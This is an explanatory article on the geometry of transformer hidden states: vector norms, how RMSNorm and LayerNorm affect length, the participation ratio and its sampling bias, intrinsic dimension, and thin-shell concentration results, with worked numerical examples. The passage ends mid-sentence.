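# The Lengths and Effective Dimension of Transformer Hidden States: What Norm Spread and Participation Ratio Show

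## What is a hidden state, and what do its length and direction mean?

A transformer is the neural network design behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. Some authors call it an activation or an embedding. Like any vector, it has a length and a direction, and much research on how language models work internally begins by measuring both.

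### From tokens to hidden states

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one learned vector per vocabulary entry, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. These vectors had 512 coordinates. The number of coordinates, written d, has since grown. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measured eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and d from 2,880 to 8,192. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has d = 4,096.

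A stack of layers follows, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The block then takes the dot product of one position's query with each position's key, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. It divides these scores by the square root of the key's dimension and applies softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. It uses the resulting weights to average the values, and another matrix maps that average back to d coordinates. Each attention block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel; the 2017 model had eight, each in 64 dimensions. In a model that generates text from left to right, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

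The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the 2017 model, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 to 2,048 coordinates, adds a learned constant, and sets negative entries to zero. A second matrix and constant then bring the result back to 512 coordinates.

Neither block replaces the vector it started from. The model adds each block's output to what was already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, the hidden state after K blocks is the token's embedding plus K added vectors:

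$$\mathbf{x}_K = \mathbf{x}_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k$$

Here F_k is the output of block k at that position. In the usual shorthand, blocks "read" from the stream and "write" to it.

At the end comes the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token i, its logit, is the dot product of its row **u**_i with the final vector **h**:

$$\ell_i = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}$$

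Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A token scores highly when **h** has a large component along that token's row, its readout direction. Turning **h** towards a different row can change which token scores highest. Doubling the length of **h** doubles every score, which keeps the tokens in the same order but raises the probability of the top one. For example, two tokens with scores 2 and 1 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and with scores 4 and 2 they have 0.88 and 0.12. Most current models remove this effect of length by normalising **h** just before the readout.

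### Length, angle and variance in a small example

Four vectors with three coordinates each are enough to define everything that the later measurements need.

| Vector | Coordinates | Length | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (0, 2, 1) |
| B | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | (0, 1, 2) |
| C | (2, −2, −1) | 3 | (0, −2, −1) |
| D | (2, −1, −2) | 3 | (0, −1, −2) |

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For A = (2, 2, 1), the norm is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. Dividing a vector by its norm gives its direction, a vector of length one. For A, the direction is approximately (0.67, 0.67, 0.33).

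The dot product of A and B is 2·2 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 8. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on direction. For A and B it is 8/(3·3) = 0.89, which means they point in nearly the same direction. The dot product of A and D is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so they are at right angles.

The mean vector is the coordinate-by-coordinate average of the set, here (2, 0, 0). Subtracting it lowers the cosine between A and D from 0 to −0.8, and between A and B from 0.89 to 0.8. A large shared mean raises the cosines between vectors, so a reported cosine similarity between hidden states means little unless we know whether the researchers subtracted the mean first.

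Covariance describes how the vectors scatter around their mean **m**. For n vectors it is the matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{m})(\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{m})^\top$$

whose entry in row j and column k averages the product of the deviations in coordinates j and k. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead.) For the four vectors,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 2.5 & 2\\ 0 & 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

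The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The first coordinate never varies, so its variance is zero. The off-diagonal 2 means that the second and third coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so the original axes describe the scatter poorly.

An eigenvector of the covariance matrix C is a direction **v** that the matrix scales without turning, so that C**v** = λ**v**. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance of the data along **v**. The eigenvalues here are 4.5 along (0, 1, 1), 0.5 along (0, 1, −1) and 0 along (1, 0, 0). These directions, in descending order of variance, are the principal components, and the ordered list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum. The total variance is 5, so the first component accounts for 90% of it. The participation ratio condenses the spectrum into one number, a count of effective dimensions.

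The vectors' lengths depend on their mean, which covariance subtracts. The average squared length of the four vectors is 9, of which 4 is the squared length of the mean vector (2² + 0² + 0²) and 5 is the total variance. For any set of vectors, the average squared length is the sum of these two quantities.

Rotating all four vectors together would change their coordinates but not the lengths, cosines or eigenvalues. This is useful for hidden states because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream along with every matrix that interacts with it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Their argument leaves out normalisation.

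### What RMSNorm and LayerNorm do to a vector

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. LayerNorm, the operation in the 2017 transformer, computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \gamma\odot\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and the gain γ and bias β are learned vectors. The number μ is the average of one vector's coordinates, not the mean vector of a set of vectors.

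Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, conjectured that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and could do without the subtraction. Their RMSNorm drops both the subtraction and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \gamma\odot\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x})},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2}$$

In Zhang and Sennrich's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it.

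The effect on length follows in one line. The root mean square of a vector is its norm divided by √d, so dividing by it gives

$$\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x})}=\sqrt d\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

which is the direction of **x** times √d. Before the gain, then, every nonzero vector comes out with length √d, whatever its length going in. At d = 4,096 that is 64. Vector A has a root mean square of √3 ≈ 1.73 and becomes (1.15, 1.15, 0.58), with length 1.73. A vector ten times as long, (20, 20, 10), becomes exactly the same thing.

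LayerNorm without gain and bias also produces length √d, but it can change angles. A becomes (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and B becomes (0.71, −1.41, 0.71). Their cosine similarity falls from 0.89 to −0.5 because most of what they had in common was a positive average coordinate, which LayerNorm subtracts. The three-dimensional example exaggerates this effect. With d = 4,096, the subtraction removes one direction out of 4,096, and how much the angle changes depends on how much of each vector lay along that direction.

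Implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that this makes the output slightly shorter than √d. The difference is usually negligible. With ε = 0.00001, an input with a root mean square of 1 gives an output of length 63.9997 instead of 64, but an input with a root mean square of 0.01 gives a length of about 61.

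The learned gain matters more. It stretches each axis by a different factor, and a sphere stretched in this way is an ellipsoid. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, prove that every output **z** of RMSNorm satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{z_i^2}{\gamma_i^2}=d$$

Vectors A and B have the same length before the gain is applied. A gain of (1, 2, 1) turns A into (1.15, 2.31, 0.58), with length 2.65, and B into (1.15, 1.15, 1.15), with length 2. The output length always lies between √d times the smallest absolute gain and √d times the largest, so with gains between 0.5 and 1.5 at d = 4,096, it can be anywhere from 32 to 96. LayerNorm's bias also moves the centre of the ellipsoid away from the origin, as *Traveling Words* (2023) describes.

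A block immediately multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix, so software can fold the gain into that matrix without changing the model's outputs. The normalised vectors then lie on the sphere again. Published measurements of the same model can therefore show normalised vectors with identical or varying lengths, depending on whether the software folds in the gain.

### The raw stream and the normalised copy

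Where a design places the normalisation determines whether any of this applies to the hidden state itself. Writing F for an attention or feed-forward block, the two classic arrangements are

$$\text{post-norm:}\quad \mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}+F(\mathbf{x}))$$

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad \mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{x}+F(\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The 2017 transformer is post-norm, meaning that it normalises the stream after every addition, so its hidden states lie on an ellipsoid. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start very small and increase gradually. Pre-norm models can train without this warm-up, and pre-norm has since become standard.

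In a pre-norm model, each block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream, while the stream itself remains an unnormalised running sum. Its length isn't fixed and can grow considerably with depth. The model applies a final norm between the last layer and the unembedding, so "the last hidden state" may mean either the raw sum or the output of that norm.

Kan and colleagues also describe peri-norm, a newer arrangement that normalises both a block's input and its output. Peri-norm limits the size of each addition, but the sum of the additions remains unnormalised. They name OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples.

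The residual stream is easily confused with its normalised copy. McCormick's *Patterns and Messages*, an otherwise helpful introduction to the residual stream, describes the normalisation layers as interrupting the stream, which is right for post-norm models but wrong for pre-norm ones. Guda argues that the length of the residual state is constrained because models normalise at every layer, but this doesn't follow for a raw pre-norm stream. Holding the stream itself at constant length requires a constraint built into the model. In *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), for example, the blocks rotate the hidden state on a sphere instead of adding to it freely.

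The measured length of a hidden state depends on whether it is recorded before or after normalization. Suppose a pre-norm model holds the raw states (2, 2, 1) and (20, 20, 10) at two positions. Their lengths are 3 and 30, but after RMSNorm, before the gain is applied, both are 1.73. RMSNorm gives every nonzero three-dimensional vector this length, so equal lengths are an empirical finding only if they are measured on the raw states.

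### Two regularities

Researchers often report that the hidden states at a given layer have nearly equal lengths, and so lie in a thin shell between two spheres of similar radius. The usual measure is the norm spread, the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. Researchers also report that most of the variance lies along a few principal components, far fewer than d. Guda reports both findings for the same eighteen models. Guda checked the lengths directly, which is better evidence for the thin shell than the argument from normalisation. To measure dimension, Guda took the state at the last token of each prompt and removed the component along the predicted token's readout direction. When the prompts asked for one-word answers, the remainder varied along roughly four effective dimensions. The number rose steeply with open-ended narrative prompts, so it depends on the text as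 well as the model.

Having similar lengths and varying mainly along a few directions are separate properties. The vectors A to D have both, with a norm spread of zero and 90% of their variance along one direction. The vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) also have equal lengths, but their variance is the same in every direction. The points (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) vary along a single direction, but their lengths range from 1 to 4, giving a norm spread of 0.45. Inferring either property from the other requires a further assumption about how the points are distributed.

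## What does the participation ratio measure, and what does it miss?

The participation ratio (PR) counts effective dimensions. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of a set of vectors along its principal components, then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^d \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^d \lambda_i^2}$$

The vectors A to D have variances of 4.5, 0.5 and 0, so their PR is 5²/(20.25 + 0.25) = 1.22. The four vectors vary in two directions, but 90% of the variance lies along one direction, so the PR is much closer to 1 than to 2.

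### The formula and its limits

If k of the d variances equal some positive number c and the rest are zero, the PR is (kc)²/(kc²) = k, which is why people read it as a count. The PR is therefore 1 when only one variance is nonzero and d when all the variances are equal. Every other spectrum falls in between. The PR is at least 1 because expanding the numerator, (Σλ)², gives all the terms of the denominator, Σλ², plus products λ_iλ_j, none of them negative. It is at most d because (Σλ)² ≤ dΣλ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

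It helps to rewrite the formula in terms of shares. Let p_i be the fraction of the total variance along component i. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The PR is computed from the sum of the squared shares of variance, and squaring makes small shares much smaller. Five hundred components with 0.1% of the variance each together hold half of it, but they add only 0.0005 to the sum. A long tail of small variances can therefore hold much of the total variance and hardly affect the PR.

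Computing the PR doesn't require the eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace of the covariance matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the matrix's squared entries. For A to D, these two sums are 5 and 20.5, as before. Rotating the vectors or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the PR unchanged. Stretching individual axes can change it, so the learned gain in RMSNorm can alter the PR of the normalised copy.

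### From glass to neurons

The formula comes from the physics of disordered materials, where physicists use it to measure how many atoms take part in a vibration or how many an electron occupies. In a perfect crystal, vibrations extend through the whole lattice. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed the vibrations of model silica glass and found that they were generally less extended than in a crystal, and most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands.

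Disorder can also confine an electron to part of a material, which physicists call Anderson localisation. If the electron's wave function has amplitude ψ_i on atom i, then |ψ_i|² is the probability of finding it there. EPFL's *Demonstration of Anderson localization* measures the spread by 1/Σ|ψ_i|⁴, which is the formula above with probabilities in place of variance shares. An electron spread evenly over N atoms gives a value of N, and one confined to a single atom gives 1. Weaire and Williams (1976), in *New numerical approach to the Anderson localization problem*, devised an efficient way to average the participation ratio over an entire energy band. The EPFL page calls this quantity the inverse participation ratio, but many physicists use that name for its reciprocal, Σ|ψ_i|⁴.

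In neuroscience, the shares p_i are shares of variance along principal components. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky, 2009) introduced 1/Σp_i² as the effective number of components in the activity of a simulated network. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) still defined dimensionality as the number of components needed to explain a fixed percentage of the variance, but *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) measured it by the PR. Researchers now also apply the PR to language models. For example, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) computes it for the residual stream at each layer of a 12-layer transformer.

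### Why a PR of 48 doesn't mean 48 dimensions

It is tempting to take a PR of 48 as saying that the data lie in a 48-dimensional subspace, give or take some noise. A simple spectrum shows how wrong this can be. Let λ_i = 1/i with d = 4,096, so that the second component has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. The variances sum to 8.895 and their squares to 1.645, giving

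$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{8.895^2}{1.645}\approx 48$$

The top 48 components hold only 50% of the variance. It takes about 690 components to reach 80%, about 1,700 to reach 90%, and about 3,750 to reach 99%.

In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that the leading components up to the PR typically explain 70–80% of the variance. That may hold for the neural recordings they have in mind, but the share depends on how fast the spectrum falls. If the variances decay exponentially, as e^(−i/k) for some large k, the PR is about 2k and the leading 2k components explain 86% of the variance. With the 1/i spectrum, the leading components up to the PR explain 50%.

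A more lopsided spectrum makes the gap larger. If one direction holds half of the variance and the remaining 4,095 share the other half evenly, the PR is 4.0, but the top four components hold only 50.04% of the variance, and reaching 90% takes 3,277 components. The largest component almost entirely determines this PR, because its squared share alone is 0.25, which keeps the PR from exceeding 4 however the other half of the variance is distributed.

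Abbott and colleagues simulated a network in which the two kinds of count differ. Its 1,000 neurons had random connections strong enough to make the activity chaotic. At one connection strength, the leading 10% of the components, about 100, accounted for 90% of the variance. The effective number of components grew with connection strength, but even at a much higher strength it was only 2% of the number of neurons, or about 20.

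Slowly decaying spectra also seem to be the normal case in transformers. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, report that hidden activations have power-law spectra with exponents below 1, and that the exponents rise gradually across layers and with fine-tuning. A power law with exponent α has λ_i proportional to i^(−α), so the 1/i spectrum has α = 1 and smaller exponents decay more slowly. The calculation for d = 4,096 shows how strongly the PR depends on α:

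| Exponent α | PR | Variance in the top PR components | Components for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 50% | about 1,700 |
| 0.75 | 316 | 47% | about 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 66% | about 3,300 |

The PR rises nearly fortyfold down the table, while the number of components needed for 90% of the variance only doubles. The PR is therefore sensitive to how steeply a spectrum starts, but it is a poor guide to how many components a compressed copy of the data would need. A variance threshold is better for that purpose, though the choice of threshold is arbitrary, and 80%, 90% and 99% give very different answers for the same spectrum.

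### Effective rank and other entropies

Effective rank is another count of dimensions that needs no threshold. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the variance shares:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Like the PR, it equals k when k directions share the variance equally. The two belong to a single family, the Rényi entropies, which have an adjustable order α (unrelated to the power-law exponent):

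$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

The exponential of H_α is a count of dimensions. At α = 0, every nonzero share counts fully, and the result is the ordinary rank of the covariance matrix. The count approaches the effective rank as α approaches 1, and equals the PR at α = 2. As α grows without limit, only the largest share matters, and the count approaches one divided by that share. Raising α gives more weight to large shares and never increases the count. For the 1/i spectrum, the four values are 4,096, 431, 48 and 8.9, so an effective rank of 431 and a PR of 48 can describe the same vectors.

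*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) tracks both the Shannon entropy and the PR of the activations inside feed-forward blocks, on the grounds that the entropy depends on the whole distribution, including small eigenvalues, while the PR mainly reflects the directions that contribute meaningfully to the variance. Four equal variances and the lopsided spectrum with half of its variance in one direction both have a PR of 4, but their effective ranks are 4 and 128. Reporting both measures takes little extra work and guards against missing such differences, though publishing the spectrum itself is better.

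### What goes into the formula

Papers apply the same formula to different things and call every result a participation ratio. The most common difference is whether the researchers subtract the mean vector first. The centred PR uses the covariance matrix, as here. The uncentred PR uses the average of **xx**ᵀ, which includes the contribution of the mean. For A to D, this adds an eigenvalue of 4 along the first axis, and the PR rises from 1.22 to 9²/(16 + 20.25 + 0.25) = 2.22. A large enough mean lowers the PR instead. If the shared first coordinate were 20 instead of 2, the added eigenvalue would be 400 and the uncentred PR would be 1.03.

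For hidden states, the main concern is that a large mean vector can keep the uncentred PR low. If the squared length of the mean vector is a fraction s of the average squared length, the largest uncentred share is at least s, so the uncentred PR can't exceed 1/s². That limit is 4 for s = 0.5 and 1.23 for s = 0.9, even if the vectors vary around their mean in thousands of directions. Centred and uncentred PR therefore measure different things, and a centred value from one paper shouldn't be compared with an uncentred value from another. It isn't always clear which one a paper reports. Abbott and colleagues, for example, describe the eigenvalues of their matrix as variances, but the matrix they print averages products of firing rates without subtracting the mean rates.

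Chun and colleagues distinguish another kind of centring, which subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, as LayerNorm does. This centring generally gives a different PR from subtracting the mean vector.

The result also depends on whether the formula takes variances or singular values. The singular values of a centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so they decay more slowly and give a higher PR. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) applies the formula to the singular values of a regression matrix. That is a legitimate summary of the matrix, but the choice can change the result greatly. Variances of 1/i have a PR of 48, while their square roots, which follow a power law with exponent 0.5, have a PR of 1,800. Reported power-law exponents are ambiguous in the same way, because an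 exponent of 0.5 for singular values is an exponent of 1 for variances.

The most confusing variant doesn't use a spectrum at all. Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, studied image generators that receive a vector telling them what to draw. They took the absolute values of that vector's coordinates and put these into the formula:

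$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

In one model, REPA, the participation ratio of a vector with 1,152 coordinates was 17.7. This measures how many of the vector's coordinates are large, not how many directions a set of vectors varies in, and it depends on the choice of axes. For example, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, but a rotation can turn it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores 4. Rotating a whole set of vectors would not change the PR of its covariance spectrum. The distinction matters especially for REPA because Pham and colleagues found cosine similarities above 99% between its vectors for nearly all pairs of image classes, so a coordinate count for any one vector mostly describes what all of them have in common.

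Dependence on the axes isn't always a fault. The physicists' version also depends on them, because an atom's position means something. Some evidence suggests that the coordinates mean something in image generators too. When Pham and colleagues set REPA's 448 smallest coordinates to zero throughout generation, its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose only from 7.17 to 7.21. Setting just the eight largest to zero raised it to 524. The coordinate count was a useful clue to what they could remove, but it doesn't measure how many directions the vectors vary in.

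### Too few samples make the PR too low

With N vectors, the centred covariance matrix has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so the measured PR can't exceed N − 1, even if the hidden states vary along more directions than that. The measured PR is also biased low when it is well below this limit. A short derivation gives the size of the bias for Gaussian data.

Let **x**₁ to **x**_N be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance C, and let Ĉ be the average of **x**_i**x**_iᵀ. On average, Ĉ has the correct trace. The trouble is in the denominator of the PR, which is a sum over all pairs of samples:

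$$\mathrm{tr}\,\hat C^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{j=1}^N(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)^2$$

For two different samples, the expected value of (**x**_i · **x**_j)² is tr C², which is the right answer. But N of the N² terms pair a sample with itself. Their expected value is (tr C)² + 2 tr C², which is much larger when the variance covers many directions, because a vector always overlaps completely with itself. Adding up both kinds of term gives

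$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}\,\hat C^2\right]=\left(1+\frac1N\right)\mathrm{tr}\,C^2+\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{N}$$

Dividing by (tr C)², and ignoring the small correction to the first term and the fluctuations of the trace, leaves

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}+\frac1N$$

If the analyst also estimates the mean from the same samples, N − 1 replaces N. The table shows the formula's predictions for 40 and 400 samples.

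| True PR | Measured with 40 samples | Measured with 400 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 48 | 22 | 43 |
| 100 | 29 | 80 |
| 400 | 36 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 286 |

With 40 samples, we can distinguish 4 dimensions from 10 but can hardly distinguish 400 from 1,000. A measured PR of 36 from 40 prompts mostly reflects the number of prompts, so it doesn't show that the model uses 36 dimensions. We can solve the formula for the true PR, but the result is very sensitive to small errors near the ceiling, where a measured value of 36 corresponds to a true value of 360, and 37 corresponds to 493. Keeping the underestimate below 10% takes about nine times as many samples as the true PR.

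N should also count only independent samples, and tokens from the same passage are not independent. Jha and Reagen use every token in a batch, treat each as an independent sample, and describe the resulting covariance as exact. It is exact for that batch, but it is only an estimate for text in general, and ten thousand tokens from ten documents give a less reliable estimate than ten thousand tokens from ten thousand documents.

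Chun and colleagues derive a more general version of the law for neuroscience, where an experimenter sees only some of the neurons as well as some of the stimuli. With P stimuli and Q neurons,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

The derivation assumes centred data, large P, Q and PR, and vectors of uniform length. If lengths vary a lot, the long vectors' overlaps with themselves inflate the sampling term. Software can read every coordinate of a language model's hidden states, so only the number of inputs limits the sample.

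The correction removes the source of the bias by leaving out terms that multiply a sample by itself and averaging only over products of distinct samples, in both the numerator and the denominator. Subtracting the mean without bias requires products of up to four distinct samples, so the method needs at least four. The corrected ratio still has a small, usually negligible bias, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes, while the ordinary one was well below 50.

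They also tested the correction on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates, using the state at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They drew random subsets and checked how quickly each estimate approached its value for the full set. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the ordinary PR was far too low at every layer. It still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right places, but it missed finer differences that the corrected estimate showed. Older studies with few prompts may therefore have valid comparisons between layers even where their absolute numbers are wrong. Because the model's true PR is unknown, the test shows that the corrected estimate is stable, not that it is accurate.

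### Intrinsic dimension and curved lines

The PR counts directions in a flat space, but points may lie near a curved surface. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. For example, a wire has an intrinsic dimension of one however it bends, because one number is enough to give a position along it.

A common way to estimate it is the two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN, which Chun and colleagues credit to Facco and others in 2017. It goes as follows:

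1. For each point, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second-nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Average the logarithm of μ over all points.
4. Take one divided by that average as the dimension.

The reason this works is that, close up, a smooth surface of dimension m looks flat, and the volume within distance r of a point grows as r^m. If the density of points is roughly constant over that small region, then, given the position of the second neighbour, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/t is (1/t)^m, so

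$$P(\mu>t)=t^{-m}$$

and the average of ln μ is 1/m. The density itself cancels out, because only a ratio of distances enters. On a line, half of the ratios exceed 2. On a two-dimensional surface, half exceed 1.41, and in ten dimensions half exceed only 1.07.

To see how far this can be from the PR, take the curve

$$\mathbf{x}(t)=(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \ldots,\ \cos 10t,\ \sin 10t)$$

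with t spread evenly between 0 and 2π. One number fixes each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But every one of the 20 coordinates has mean zero and variance ½, and no two of them are correlated. The covariance matrix is ½ times the identity, and the PR is 20, the maximum. (Every point also has the same length, √10.) With a thousand random points, neighbours sit close together along the curve and TwoNN returns a value near 1. Continuing the pattern to 4,096 coordinates gives a line with a PR of 4,096, although a thousand points would then be too far apart for TwoNN to detect that they lie on a line.

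The PR can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension, so neither is a bound on the other. For example, points filling a flat rectangle 100 units long and 1 unit wide have an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a PR of 1.0002.

How much a curve can raise the PR depends on how long it is and how sharply it bends. For recordings of neurons, Gao and colleagues showed that a trajectory lasting a time T has a PR of at most √(2/π) · T/τ, where τ is the time the pattern of activity takes to change appreciably. When two monkeys reached in eight directions, the activity depended on the time into the reach and its angle, so an idealised surface through the data would be two-dimensional. The measured PRs were 7.1 (from 109 neurons) and 4.6 (from 42), and the upper limits, given how smoothly the activity varied, were 10.5 and 8.6.

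Gao and colleagues conclude that the PR was low mainly because the task was simple and the activity smooth, and that recording more neurons would not have raised it much. As evidence, they found that discarding up to two-thirds of the neurons left the PR of short stretches of the data largely unchanged. The limit assumes inputs that vary continuously, which text doesn't, but they also consider a finite set of stimuli, for which the limit is the number of stimuli. In both cases, a low PR may reflect a narrow set of inputs rather than a restriction in the network. This could explain the roughly four dimensions that Guda found for prompts with one-word answers.

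TwoNN relies on the smallest distances in the data, where noise matters most, and in high dimensions the ratios are so close to 1 that small errors in them change the estimate a lot. Hidden states can also include exact duplicates, because in a left-to-right model, prompts that begin with the same words have identical states at those positions. r₁ is zero for these states, and the ratio is undefined until the analyst removes the duplicates.

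One can compromise between the two approaches by computing the PR only for points within some radius of a chosen point, then averaging over the choice of point. A large radius gives the ordinary PR, and a small one approaches the intrinsic dimension, since a small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat. Small patches contain few points, which makes the sampling bias severe, so Chun and colleagues apply their correction here too. On a synthetic curved surface with noise, TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension, while the corrected local PR approached the true value as the radius shrank. On recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, the corrected local PR was far below the TwoNN estimate.

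## What does the spread of lengths say about dimension?

Random vectors with thousands of independent coordinates almost always have nearly equal lengths. If vectors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin, nearly equal lengths also show that they vary in many directions, and the norm spread determines the participation ratio (PR). But a shared mean vector or dependence between coordinates can make the norm spread much smaller or larger without changing the PR, and the published measurements of hidden states don't fit a centred Gaussian.

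### Why independent coordinates give equal lengths

Suppose a vector has d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance 1. Its squared length is the sum of the d squared coordinates, which is d on average. The variances of independent terms add, so if all the coordinates follow the same distribution,

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2\right)=d\left(\mathbb{E}\,x_1^4-1\right)$$

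A standard Gaussian coordinate has a fourth moment of 3, which makes the variance 2d. At d = 4,096, the squared length is therefore 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90.5, or 2.2%. Taking the square root halves small relative changes, because √(1 + ε) ≈ 1 + ε/2. The norm spread is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2d}}{d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

which is 0.011 at d = 4,096. The lengths are about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.71. That standard deviation stays the same as d grows, while the typical length grows as √d, so the shell becomes thinner relative to its radius.

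Theorem 3.1.1 in Vershynin's textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (2018) is the standard statement of this result. It covers coordinates that are independent, have a mean square of 1 and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian or rarer. The probability that the length differs from √d by more than t is then at most 2exp(−ct²), where the constant c depends on how heavy the tails are but not on d.

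The theorem fails if the coordinates aren't independent. For example, we can draw standard Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates and double each vector with probability 1/2. The coordinates are still sub-Gaussian, uncorrelated and equal in variance, so the PR is still 4,096. But half the vectors now have lengths near 64 and half near 128, which gives a norm spread of 0.33, thirty times the Gaussian value. The random doubling makes a vector's coordinates large or small together, and the covariance matrix doesn't capture this kind of dependence.

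### Log-concave distributions

Log-concavity is another condition that can replace independence. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex shapes are log-concave, but a distribution with two separate peaks is not. The thin-shell conjecture was that the standard deviation of the length of any log-concave vector with mean zero and identity covariance stays below a fixed constant in every dimension, as it does for independent coordinates.

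The first general bound allowed the standard deviation to grow almost as fast as the length itself, by a factor of only log d less. Over nearly two decades, mathematicians reduced this to log log d, and Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, finally proved that a constant is enough. Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, then found the best possible constant for the squared length:

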